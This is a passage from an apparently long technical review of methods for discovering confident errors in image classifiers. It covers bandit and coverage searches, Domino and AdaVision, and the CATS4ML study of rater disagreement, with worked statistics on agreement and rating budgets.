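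This run assumes very large groups. In a small group, each check noticeably changes what is left, so the full algorithm gives older answers less weight. An answer's weight is the number of images left now divided by the number left just after that answer. In a group of 20 images, the first answer has a weight of 10/19, or about 0.53, after ten checks. In the actual experiment, the algorithm drew from the white cats less often than from the two groups of dogs, and it checked the chihuahuas often until it ran out of them.

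### When the bandit works

The method assumes that errors cluster, as with the white dogs, and that the available features can describe the clusters. If errors were spread evenly over the groups, past success would not help to predict where to look next. Suppose instead that a model fails on male nurses, but the features record only patches of colour. The male nurses would be scattered over many groups, and finding one would not help to find the next.

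Lakkaraju and colleagues checked how concentrated the errors were, using entropy, a measure that is lower when most errors fall into a few groups. It was 32–37% lower than when they shuffled the same items at random among groups of the same sizes. But in three of their four datasets, they had created the clusters themselves by removing whole kinds of example from the training data. (In the fourth, they trained the model on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books.)

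When it could check 20% of the confidently labelled images, the bandit came closer to the best achievable utility than random sampling or starting with the images the classifier was least confident about. It also did better than checking the images least like the training data, even though that strategy requires access to the training data.

A bandit learns little until it finds its first error, which happens sooner when large gaps in the training data make errors plentiful. If one group has an error in every 1,000 images and another has none, the first few dozen checks will most likely find no errors in either. The method is therefore better suited to finding labels that a model applies too freely than rare objects that it misses. With misses as rare as in the hate-speech example, the bandit would help only if they were heavily concentrated in a few groups.

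### Similar errors and expected errors

The bandit's utility function gives the same reward for the hundredth misclassified white chihuahua as for the first example of a new kind of error. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this rewards near-duplicates, since another error is easiest to find near the last one. They also object that the function ignores how well the errors show the extent of a blind spot, and that it values an error on a rare oddity as much as one on a common kind of image.

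They propose to score the whole set of errors by how much of the collection it "covers":

U = Σ cₓ × max sim(x, q)

The sum runs over every image x in the collection that the search covers. The model's confidence on that image is cₓ, and the maximum is the image's similarity to the nearest error q found so far. The score is zero if the search has found no errors. Similarity is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 with distance.

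For example, suppose a known error has a similarity of 0.8 to ten other images, and the model has confidence 0.9 on each of them. A near-duplicate that raises these similarities to 0.85 adds 10 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.45. An error of a new kind, with a similarity of 0.8 to five images that no earlier error covered, adds 5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 3.6. These figures leave out what the found images add by covering themselves. The bandit's rule gives both errors the same reward.

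The search algorithm estimates the probability that each unchecked image is an error, multiplies it by the coverage that error would add, and checks the image with the highest product. It bases its first estimates on the model's confidence and revises them for a whole group of images after each check. Bansal and Weld tested this on cats and dogs too, but removed black cats from the training photographs and looked for cats that the model labelled "dog". Most of the first five errors that a bandit algorithm with ideal choices of group would return were striped tabbies near what looked like a cage. The five errors that the coverage search found were more varied.

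On the image dataset, the coverage search scored 46% higher than the bandit and reached 48% of the score of a similar search that was given the locations of all the errors in advance. Both figures use the coverage score, which the bandit was not designed to maximise, so its lower score is unsurprising. The measure also has weaknesses for photographs. Bansal and Weld computed similarity from raw pixels, so two photographs of the same cat against different backgrounds could count as far apart. An error also gets credit for covering its neighbours even if the model labels all of them correctly, so a lone error in a crowded region can score highly.

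Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, raise a different problem. A perfectly calibrated classifier gets 35% of its answers wrong at confidence 0.65, so a search can collect many "high-confidence" errors just above that threshold without discovering any weakness. They divide the number of errors found by the number that the confidence scores would lead one to expect:

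ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

A well-calibrated classifier should make 15 errors on 50 images at confidence 0.70, so finding 15 gives a ratio of errors found to errors expected of 1. Finding five errors among 50 images at confidence 0.95 is more informative, although the count is lower, because only 2.5 are expected and the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 may only mean that the classifier is overconfident everywhere, so it needs to be compared with the ratio for randomly sampled images.

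Their own search looks for items whose label changes after a smaller alteration than is usual for items of the same confidence. They tested it against the bandit, the coverage search and random sampling on text, speech sounds and yeast proteins, but not on images. On the text, their search had a ratio close to 1 and the other three had lower ratios. On the speech sounds, theirs was about 2 and the others were all around 1 or just above. So on these two datasets, the bandit and the coverage search found roughly as many errors as would be expected by chance, or fewer.

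Bennette and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which the bandit, the coverage search and random sampling all chose items that were similarly spread out. This result casts some doubt on whether rewarding variety helps in practice. The five tabbies and other cats that Bansal and Weld show are a vivid illustration but a very small sample.

### Contradict the Machine

People only supply labels in all these searches, whereas in Beat the Machine they did all the searching. Vandenhof and Law (2019) combine the two approaches for text in *Contradict the Machine*. They first fit short rules that approximate when the model confidently gives a label. For film reviews, one rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A bandit algorithm then chooses a rule, and a worker sees a random review that fits the rule and that the model has confidently labelled positive.

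If the review is actually negative, the worker reports an error. If it is positive, the worker either gives up or tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, such as "The best part was the end credits." The rewritten review counts as an unknown unknown only if the model confidently classifies it as positive. Each error earns one point, minus a fixed amount for the worker's action.

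Vandenhof and Law recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and compared their method with Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit on three datasets. Their method's total utility was 67.5% higher for film reviews, 32.1% higher for food reviews and 68.5% higher for text messages. Part of this advantage comes from the method's use of newly written examples, whereas the bandit can use only the texts in the collection. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with a bandit, so the gain did not come from how the rules were selected. The rules themselves mattered a lot, except for the film reviews, where they approximated the model poorly.

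A worker can't rewrite a photograph as easily as a text, and CATS4ML accepted only unaltered photographs. But a person can still search for photographs that break a rule the model seems to follow. For example, if a model seems to label every kitchen worktop "microwave", a person can look for a photograph of a worktop without a microwave.

### Comparing captions with the model's features

Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, use people's descriptions to find images that a model classifies differently. They trained a classifier on about 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains. The test set also contained aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks, for which the classifier had no label. It labelled one aeroplane a bird with confidence 0.999.

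The method describes each test image in two ways, by the features that a neural network computes and by the nouns in captions from five people. It merges synonyms among the nouns and gives more weight to unusual words. For each image that the classifier labels with confidence of at least 0.65, the method ranks the most similar images under each description. An aeroplane might be close to birds in the network's features but close to other aeroplanes in the captions. The less the two rankings agree, the more suspicious the image. The method labels each of the 100 most suspicious images with the most frequent noun in its captions, adds them to the training set, retrains the classifier and repeats the process with a new test set.

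Accuracy rose from 0.46 in the first round to 0.82 by the tenth. When Han and colleagues added only images of the three missing classes, accuracy reached 0.83 by the fifth round, but a developer could do this only after learning which classes were missing. The classifier's confidence in its wrong answers for those classes also fell significantly within the first few rounds, so some unknown unknowns became known unknowns.

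The selection is less impressive, because a random draw from the whole test set would have done about as well in the first round. The missing classes made up 51% of the test set and 55 of the 100 chosen images. Han and colleagues report more errors than the bandit or the coverage search found for the same number of selected images, but the comparison leaves out the work of writing the captions. Five people had described each of the roughly 1,000 test images before the method selected 100 (the experiment used existing captions from COCO, a public image dataset). With those captions, a developer could find most of the errors by comparing the most frequent noun with the model's label. The method is interesting as a way of detecting disagreement, but as tested it does not save people from inspecting every image.

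### Automatic discovery of error groups

If a collection already has correct labels, the errors are trivial to find, but it is hard to see what they have in common. Algorithms for finding these patterns look for groups of images on which the model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one that also names the groups it finds.

Domino first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, which places images and text in the same space. The embedding of a photograph of a snowy road is therefore close to that of the words "snowy road".

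Domino then fits a mixture model, which describes the collection statistically as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group has a typical position and spread in the embedding space, and a typical mix of true labels and of the classifier's answers. One setting controls how much weight the labels and answers get relative to the content of the images. With too little weight, the groups look coherent but contain few errors, and with too much, the images in a group share a type of error but nothing else.

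Domino names a group of images by averaging their embeddings and subtracting the average embedding for the group's main class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one closest to the result. For a group of dogs in snow, subtracting the average dog embedding should leave something close to "snow".

Real datasets rarely come with a list of the groups on which a model fails, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests with known answers, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made a subgroup rare in the training data or gave it wrong labels. In others, they made the label correlate with something irrelevant, as when most photographs of birds also show sky. Some tests used trained models and others used simulated ones. Domino recovered the planted group in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs,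 the phrase it ranked highest was the group's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on how the researchers had planted the group.

Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the groups, even though every test was built to contain at least one. In the tests with irrelevant cues, a baseline that only sorted images by their true label and the model's answer did better than Domino's clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. They measured whether Domino found the right images and words, and left the question of when its explanations are useful to later user studies.

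### AdaVision and searching by description

An algorithm can only group errors on images that are in its labelled test set. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that lets a person search LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images, by describing what to look for.

In AdaVision, the user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves the images closest to those words. The model under test labels the images, and the user marks a few of the labels as right or wrong, or the images as off-topic. For the next round, AdaVision combines the topic's embedding with the embeddings of up to three images from the topic, preferably ones the model got wrong, and retrieves images close to the result. If the model has missed two stop signs covered in snow, the next batch should contain more snow-covered signs. A small classifier,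 retrained after every round, puts likely failures first so that the user has less to check.

When a topic stops yielding errors, AdaVision uses GPT-3, a language model, to suggest new topics. It prompts GPT-3 with, for example, a request for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see, along with earlier topics on which the vision model being tested often failed. The user decides which suggestions to pursue and whether the vision model has really failed.

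Gao and colleagues asked 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to test strong commercial and research models. Each person had one round of 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and another with a plain version that retrieved images by topic name only. People found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool, and 12 of the 40 found at least two distinct failure-prone topics with it, compared with one using the plain version. They also rated the search less difficult with the full tool, at 3.05 on a five-point scale compared with 4.10.

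The plain version lacked GPT-3's suggestions, the blended retrieval and the sorting, so the study cannot show how much GPT-3 alone contributed. In a separate experiment on 12 broad topics, blended retrieval alone found more failures in 100 images than searching by topic name.

Some of the failures look obvious in hindsight. The classifier ViT-H/14 tended to predict "microwave" for images containing a kitchen worktop and "cauldron" for images containing a witch's hat. Google's object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. AdaVision counts every failure, whatever the model's confidence, so a user who wants unknown unknowns has to filter the results by confidence score.

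### People and algorithms on the same model

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on six classes from ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. They took five descriptions of failures per class from each method. Domino's descriptions came from ImageNet's validation images, and AdaVision's came from 20-minute sessions by users or, for two of the classes, by one of the researchers. To test a description, the researchers retrieved new images for it, kept the first 50 that matched and counted how often the model named something that was not in the picture.

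| Descriptions from | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision topics came from testing ViT-H/14 alone, yet they were also hard for ResNet-50, an older network. Domino had analysed each network separately.

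These percentages exclude the Domino descriptions that made no sense or did not mention the object, which were 61.6% of those from templates and 33.3% of those from the captioning model. One was "a photo of skiing at sandal". Even a clear description can miss the cause of a failure. ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". According to Gao and colleagues, a 2023 human evaluation of algorithms like Domino found the same problem, and also found that clusters can reflect a few chance errors. AdaVision users discover this quickly because the next batch of images shows whether the failure continues.

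The comparison favours AdaVision in several ways. Its users searched five billion images, while Domino grouped errors from ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per class. At ViT-H/14's accuracy of roughly 90% on bananas and brooms, that leaves about five errors per class. The researchers also chose the five AdaVision topics with the most failures in each class, and tested all descriptions on AdaVision's collection, although they excluded images its users had already seen. The larger collection and the choice of topics therefore account for some of the difference, and the experiment does not show how much is due to human judgement.

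The study shows that people with a good search tool can find and describe failures that Domino did not identify from a small validation set. It gives no evidence about failures that Domino finds and people miss, because Gao and colleagues compared failure rates without checking for real failures that only Domino had found. The results of Vandenhof and Law come a little closer to such evidence. Many of the errors they report were texts that the algorithm had picked from the collection, and many others were texts that workers had rewritten. But the workers never searched the collection unaided, so nobody knows how many of the algorithm's finds they would have missed.

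## Labelling images on which people disagree

A classifier's answer can be counted as an error only if the correct label is known, and for CATS4ML that turned out to be hard to establish. Aroyo and Paritosh had asked for photographs that "humans can reliably interpret" and that models get confidently wrong, although they also complained in their announcement that benchmarks leave out ambiguous scenes. Of the 10,668 unique image-label pairs that participants submitted, raters agreed that the label applied to 4,300 (40.3%) and that it did not apply to 2,264 (21.2%). The other 4,104 (38.5%) were ambiguous, meaning that neither yes nor no got enough votes.

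### Two rating tasks

Parrish and colleagues had people judge the collection in two tasks. In the first, a rater saw one photograph with one label, such as "bird", and chose "Bird", "Not Bird" or "Unable to tell". Each pair received 19 ratings, seven from the United States, seven from India and five from Canada. The raters were professionals who had done other labelling work, but they got no training for this task. They took 5.6 seconds per pair on average and could not go back to change an answer.

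The second task covered the 8,326 pairs on which at least one model's answer had differed from that of most raters, or on which the raters had disagreed a lot among themselves. For each pair, 14 new raters, half of them American and half Indian, saw the label and a machine's answer, "yes" or "no", and judged whether the machine was right. If they thought it was wrong, they picked a reason from a list, such as "artistic depiction of the label". They had written guidelines and could revise earlier answers. To compare the two tasks, Parrish and colleagues converted these judgments into votes on the label. For example, a rater who judged a machine's "no" to be wrong was counted as voting "yes".

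A pair counts as a clear yes or a clear no if at least 66% of raters gave that answer. That threshold is 13 votes out of 19, 10 out of 14, or 22 out of 33 when the two tasks are pooled. "Unsure" votes count towards the total, so a pair can be ambiguous because raters are split between yes and no, or because many cannot tell.

In the first task, "unsure" was the most common answer for 2,039 pairs, or 19% of the collection (the paper gives 21.5%). One of these pairs was a photograph of a meal with the label "Thanksgiving", and another was a photograph of people in white coats with the label "physician". The labels may well have been right, but the photographs did not show the date of the meal or the people's profession. Many labelling tasks offer only yes and no, which would have forced these raters to guess.

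### Measuring agreement

Raters who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Parrish and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is how often two raters give different answers to the same image-label pair. Dₑ, the disagreement expected by chance, is how often two answers drawn at random from the collection differ. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

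Alpha can be low even when raters usually agree. Suppose two raters differ 15% of the time. If yes and no answers are equally common overall, two random answers differ half the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70. If 90% of all answers are yes, two random answers differ only 18% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.18, or about 0.17.

Alpha was 0.47 in the first task and 0.20 in the second. The change of question may not explain the whole drop. The second task was harder because it left out the pairs on which people and models had all largely agreed. Alpha also falls when one answer dominates, and in the second task clear yes verdicts outnumbered clear no verdicts by more than three to one.

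In the first task, alpha was 0.57 among the Indian raters, 0.53 among the Americans and 0.38 among the Canadians. (The American figure comes from the 2023 preprint by Parrish and colleagues. The 2024 paper gives 0.57 for both India and the United States, probably by mistake.) All the Canadian ratings came from five people, too few to support any conclusion about Canada. In the second task, alpha was 0.36 among the Indians and 0.13 among the Americans.

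Parrish and colleagues also compared raters across countries in the first task, using a related measure on the same scale. Agreement was 0.54 between India and the United States, 0.51 between the United States and Canada, and 0.47 between India and Canada. After correction for chance, American raters therefore agreed with Indian raters about as much as with each other.

The raters' country still mattered a lot for some images. When asked whether one drawing was a "bird", 92% of the Americans said yes and 86% of the Indians were unsure. Parrish and colleagues suggest that cultural background influences such judgements. The rater pools may also have had different habits about when to choose "unsure".

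On average, the effect of country looks small. In a statistical breakdown of the answers, country by itself explained 1.0% of the variation, compared with 5.7% for the label and 7.9% for the task. These figures are rough because the researchers first adjusted for each rater's habits. Every rater worked in one country and on one task, so that adjustment may have removed part of the country and task effects.

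### Which labels divided the raters

The table shows the pooled verdicts for nine of the 23 labels.

| Label | Clear yes | Clear no | Ambiguous | Total | Share ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 9 | 19 | 187 | 215 | 87% |
| Thanksgiving | 9 | 7 | 78 | 94 | 83% |
| Bird | 1,305 | 43 | 1,433 | 2,781 | 52% |
| Lipstick | 451 | 20 | 465 | 936 | 50% |
| Canoe | 63 | 488 | 382 | 933 | 41% |
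| Smile | 721 | 53 | 261 | 1,035 | 25% |
| Muffin | 19 | 428 | 92 | 539 | 17% |
| Chopsticks | 108 | 702 | 67 | 877 | 8% |
| Graduation | 49 | 3 | 3 | 55 | 5% |

The type of label is a poor guide to how much people disagree. Thanksgiving and graduation are both events, but raters could seldom settle whether a photograph showed Thanksgiving, while they almost always could for graduation. Half the bird pairs are ambiguous, even though a bird is an object that most people recognise at once. Parrish and colleagues found raters divided or unsure about paintings of birds, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. Presumably these raters could see what the picture showed, and the difficulty was deciding whether to call it a bird.

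Any one model can make at most 4,300 false negatives on the collection, one for each clear yes, and 2,264 false positives, one for each clear no. Ambiguous pairs have no agreed answer, so Parrish and colleagues left them out when they counted how many models each image had fooled.

The overall ambiguous share of 38.5% depends heavily on what participants chose to submit. Birds account for 35% of the ambiguous pairs, and without them the share would be 33.9%. Participants were also looking for photographs that would confuse a machine, and many of these probably confuse people too. People would very likely disagree less about a random sample of Open Images.

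### How the question changes the answer

One photograph in the collection is paired with the label "lipstick". In the first task, 13 of the 19 raters said yes, the minimum for a clear yes. In the second task, the raters saw that the machine's answer was "no", and 10 of the 14 accepted it, the minimum for a clear no. Pooling the two tasks gives 17 yes votes out of 33 (52%), which makes the pair ambiguous. A model that withholds the label has therefore made a false negative according to the first task but is right according to the second.

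The original release of the CATS4ML data summarised only five human ratings per pair. For the lipstick photograph, five votes drawn at random from the 33 would produce a yes majority 53% of the time, so the result would depend largely on which five were drawn.

The next table shows how the verdicts changed for all the pairs that raters judged in both tasks.

| First task | Yes in the second task | No in the second task | Ambiguous in the second task |
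|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2,714 | 6 | 464 |
| No | 9 | 845 | 614 |
| Ambiguous | 1,561 | 325 | 1,787 |

35.8% of the pairs changed category. Only 15 pairs, including the lipstick photograph, moved between a clear yes and a clear no. Nearly all the other changes crossed the 66% line.

Chance alone would produce many such crossings. If 60% of all possible raters would say yes to a pair and the rest no, a random panel of 19 would give it a clear yes about 31% of the time, and a random panel of 14 about 28% of the time. Two such panels answering exactly the same question would put the pair in different categories more than 40% of the time. So the 35.8% cannot all be attributed to the new question, although many of the pairs were less borderline than this one.

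Chance does not explain the direction of the changes, however. For these pairs, clear yes verdicts rose from 3,184 to 4,284, while clear no verdicts fell from 1,468 to 1,176. The list of reasons in the second task may be partly responsible. A rater who reads that a machine can be wrong because of an "artistic depiction of the label" may conclude that a painting of a bird counts as a bird. The first task gave no such hint. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. A "bird" image that was ambiguous in the first task got a clear yes in the second, where 79% of raters gave artistic depiction as a reason for the machine's error.

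Seeing the machine's answer may also have swayed people. Parrish and colleagues show one randomly chosen example of each of the six kinds of change. In five of them, including the lipstick photograph, the votes moved towards the machine's answer. (For the sixth, a captioned picture of a flycatcher, the two versions of the paper give different machine answers.) Six examples are too few to establish a pattern. Counting all the changes separately for machine answers of "yes" and "no" would be a better test.

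Parrish and colleagues conclude that small changes in how a task is framed can alter the result. That is plausible, but the changes here were not small. The second task had different raters, none of them Canadian, and added written guidelines and the option to revise. To isolate the effect of wording, an organiser would have to randomly assign raters from one pool to one of the two questions and keep everything else the same.

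According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the people who labelled ImageNet saw a label that an automatic search had proposed and confirmed or rejected it without knowing the other classes. People asked in this way often confirmed, as a group, several mutually exclusive labels for an image with a single object. The official label then depended on which one the search had proposed. The first CATS4ML task also presented one label with no alternatives, so raters may have accepted some labels that they would not have chosen if they had seen a better one.

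### How many raters to ask

More votes would help with some pairs, but settling the borderline ones would take a large number. If 95% of people would say yes to a pair, a panel of five will reach the 66% threshold about 98% of the time. If 60% would say yes, the share of yes votes has a standard error of 11 percentage points in a panel of 19 and 8.5 points in a panel of 33. Reducing it to 3 points, half the distance between 60% and the threshold, would take about 270 raters.

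CATS4ML used about 319,000 ratings, an average of 30 per pair. Five per pair would have required about 53,000. An organiser with less money could start with five and add more only where those five disagree. This would miss some contested pairs whose first five ratings happened to agree, so extra ratings for a random sample of the unanimous pairs would be a sensible check.

Often, though, the aim is to compare two models on the whole test set, not to decide the label of each image. A fixed budget can pay for many items with few ratings each or few items with many ratings each. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, argue that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. They also stress that the best split between items and ratings depends on how one scores the models.

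The advice rests on simulations by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a statistical model of human answers to five sets of ratings, all of text. In each simulation, model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, and model B does the same with some random noise added. A is therefore better by construction, and the simulations measure how many ratings are needed to show this with statistical significance. "Accuracy" compares each model's most common answer with the most common human answer. "Total variation" compares the whole spread of answers by adding up the differences between the model's share and the human share for each possible answer. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that was enough at one level of noise, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

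| Ratings of | Budget for accuracy | Budget for total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive texts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five cases, so the advice to use more than ten raters applies mainly to scores that account for the spread of opinion. CATS4ML compared models' answers with a supermajority label, which is closer to measuring accuracy.

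Anyone building a collection of found errors should be careful with the figures for total variation. With 1,000 ratings and 120 per comment, the test contains only about eight comments, and in the last row it contains a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. An image classifier may do very well on most photographs but fail on nearly every one of a white dog, and a test with eight photographs could easily include no white dogs. The simulated models also give many varying answers to each item, as a group of people would, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same scores each time. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their results on newly collected data.

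Earlier evidence also favours more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared rating a set of documents once each with rating half as many documents twice each. The single ratings gave more stable rankings of the machine translation systems. The paper tested only one and two ratings per item, so it doesn't show whether 20 would do better.

All these budgets may be too low if the same people rate many items. A person who thinks drawings of birds are not birds will repeat that judgement on every drawing, so a thousand of their votes contain less information than a thousand votes from different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. For toxic comments that people had rated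 in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to compare two models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. CATS4ML's first task had only 41 raters, who rated an average of 4,726 pairs each. Organisers should therefore count raters as well as ratings, and publish an anonymous rater identifier with each vote so that others can check for individual habits.

### What to do with ambiguous pairs

The simplest remedy is to drop the images on which people disagree. Every remaining pair then has a label that most people accept, and a developer cannot easily dismiss a model's error as a matter of opinion. But this would leave only 16 of the 94 Thanksgiving pairs and 28 of the 215 coach pairs, and these would be the kind of easy image that Aroyo and Paritosh considered too common in benchmarks.

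The result also depends on how strict the rule is. The contest run by Brown and colleagues rejected an image if any judge was in doubt, and judges could choose "definitely yes" only if they were confident that no other judge would guess "no". If each judge independently has a 95% chance of giving a particular image a definite yes, three judges will be unanimous about 86% of the time, but 19 judges will be unanimous only about 38% of the time. A unanimity rule therefore becomes stricter with each added judge, unlike a percentage threshold.

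Another remedy is to keep the distribution of votes and compare the model's score with it. The lipstick photograph would have a target of 0.52, the share of raters who said yes. A score of 0.5 would be close, scores of 0.02 and 0.98 would both be far off, and no one would have to decide whether there is lipstick in the picture. However, a classifier's score normally estimates how likely the label is to be correct, not the share of people who would accept it. A score of 0.5 could mean that people would disagree about the picture, or only that the model cannot make out the mouth. Votes of "unsure" also have no obvious equivalent in a yes-or-no score.

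If people disagree about what a word covers, the organiser can rewrite the definition. Brown and colleagues did this by requiring the bird to be real, which excluded paintings and toys. The right definition depends on what the model is for. Someone searching a photo library for "bird" may want paintings, while a program that counts wildlife should ignore them. The pairs then need new ratings. A developer should also check which definition the training labels followed, because a model that learned to label paintings of birds as "bird" is correct under the old definition. If a photograph doesn't show whether it was taken at Thanksgiving, a new definition won't help, but the organiser could add information such as the date or replace the label with something visible, such as "roast turkey".

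Parrish and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from the communities that the model will affect. They chose their own three countries because English is a dominant language there and researchers commonly recruit raters there. That choice was convenient but has little to do with who might use an image classifier. Local raters would be valuable for labels such as "funeral" or "athlete", whose appearance and meaning vary between places. But raters from the same country agreed only moderately in the first task, so an organiser who recruits from a single community still needs a rule for split votes.

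### Whether a model can be wrong about an ambiguous pair

Parrish and colleagues write that there cannot be a single "gold standard" for labels, and they want developers to measure disagreement and look for its causes. Korn and Welty object that reducing several ratings to the most common answer hides how divided the raters were. This information is worth keeping because the users of a classifier will presumably disagree about roast chickens too, and a developer who sees that half the bird pairs are ambiguous learns that the label needs a better definition. Developers can also use the votes to find a kind of overconfidence that ordinary scoring ignores, where a model gives a score of 0.98 to a label that only half of people accept.

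On the other hand, an unknown unknown is by definition an input that the model gets wrong, and a model cannot be wrong if there is no correct answer. If every disagreement with a bare majority counted as an error, whether the lipstick photograph was an error would depend on who happened to vote. This rule would also reward participants for submitting debatable images, which are easier to find than real failures. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) raises a similar concern about photographs with several objects. ImageNet allows one label per photograph, so a classifier can be marked wrong for correctly naming a different object in the picture. CATS4ML avoids that problem by judging each label separately, but its ambiguous pairs still have no correct answer to mark a model against.

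The objection is convincing for pairs on which the votes split between yes and no, but much weaker for some of the pairs that are ambiguous because raters were unsure. For one photograph with the label "smile", nine of the 19 raters in the first task said no, ten were unsure and nobody said yes. The pair was ambiguous under the 66% rule because only 47% said no. Yet a model that confidently labelled the photograph "smile" would have given a label that none of the 19 raters had confirmed. If the organiser publishes separate counts of yes, no and unsure votes, instead of only the verdict "ambiguous", others can find such cases.

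## Sorting the errors into failure modes

A developer with several thousand misclassified photographs has to work out what the errors have in common before fixing anything. Parrish and colleagues sorted the CATS4ML errors by how many models made them and by the reasons people gave for them.

### How many models each pair fooled

Parrish and colleagues ran six classifiers on the collection and compared their answers with the raters' verdicts. They could do this only for the 6,564 image-label pairs with a clear yes or no. They define a pair's adversariality as the number of classifiers that disagree with the verdict.

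| Models fooled | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,784 | 27.2% |
| 1 | 1,207 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 1,426 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 578 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 472 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 387 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 710 | 10.8% |

(The paper gives 2.7% for the 472 pairs that fooled four models, probably because someone swapped the digits. 472 is 7.2% of 6,564, and with that figure the column adds up to 100%.)

Of the pairs, 72.8% fooled at least one model and 10.8% (710 pairs) fooled all six. The average model was wrong on 35% of the pairs. If six models with that error rate made their mistakes independently, only about 13 pairs would fool all of them, so these models share many errors.

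Other classifiers would not necessarily fail on the same 710. All six models were non-public variants of InceptionV2, a Google network design, and dated from 2015 to 2022. Google had used some of them for Open Images, so a participant who spotted a wrong "muffin" label in the dataset had probably found an error by one of the six before the test began.

The counts, like the points in the challenge, don't depend on confidence, so they don't show which of the 710 pairs are unknown unknowns.

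### Eight reasons for an error

Two members of the research team with long experience of vision models went through 2,035 pairs, about a fifth of the collection, comparing each photograph with the models' answers. They proposed a list of reasons for the errors and revised it with the rest of the team. The 14 raters in the second task then chose from this list, and could add a second reason if one was not enough.

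| Reason | Meaning | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | The picture shows something shaped like the labelled object | Machine wrongly answers "muffin" |
| Misleading background | The model relied too much on the surroundings | Machine misses a bird |
| Atypical depiction | The subject is there but looks unusual | Machine misses a child |
| Missing usual context | The subject lacks its normal surroundings, for example because there is no background | Machine misses an athlete |
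| Artistic depiction | The picture is a drawing, painting or other artwork | Machine misses a bird |
| Ambiguous label | People can understand the word in different ways | Machine wrongly answers "construction worker" |
| Poor image quality | The picture itself has a defect | Machine wrongly answers "selfie" |
| Other | None of the above | Machine misses a smile |

Of these reasons, visual similarity mostly explains false positives, as when a model labels a bat "bird", while atypical and artistic depictions mostly explain false negatives. How often each reason appears therefore depends on what participants chose to submit. If they had sent in more muffins and fewer birds, visual similarity would probably have come up more often, even with the same models.

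### What the raters blamed

Parrish and colleagues assigned a reason to a pair if at least 25% of the 14 raters (four or more) chose it, so a pair could have several reasons or none. The table covers the 4,671 pairs that had a clear label, had fooled at least one model and had gone through the second task.

| Reason | All pairs | Pairs that fooled two models | Pairs that fooled four | Pairs that fooled six |
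|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical depiction | 1,768 (38%) | 59% | 48% | 33% |
| Misleading background | 1,294 (28%) | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Visual similarity | 1,083 (23%) | 15% | 31% | 55% |
| Other | 1,035 (22%) | 39% | 23% | 18% |
| Ambiguous label | 117 (3%) | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Artistic depiction | 59 (1%) | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Poor image quality | 45 (1%) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Missing usual context | 12 (under 1%) | under 1% | 1% | 0% |

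Across all rated pairs, visual similarity is the third most frequently identified reason for model errors, behind atypical depiction and misleading background. The paper calls it the most frequent, which is true of the pairs that fooled all six models. A developer who relied on that claim might focus on lookalikes when atypical depiction is a more common problem.

These figures include almost no errors that only one model made. Raters gave only 97 reasons for the 1,137 pairs with such errors, presumably because the machine answer they saw was usually right, so there was no error to explain.

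The count for artistic depictions is probably also too low, because many of these pairs ended up ambiguous and therefore have no adversariality. "Other" applies to more than a fifth of the pairs, which suggests that the list of failure modes is incomplete or that raters often couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

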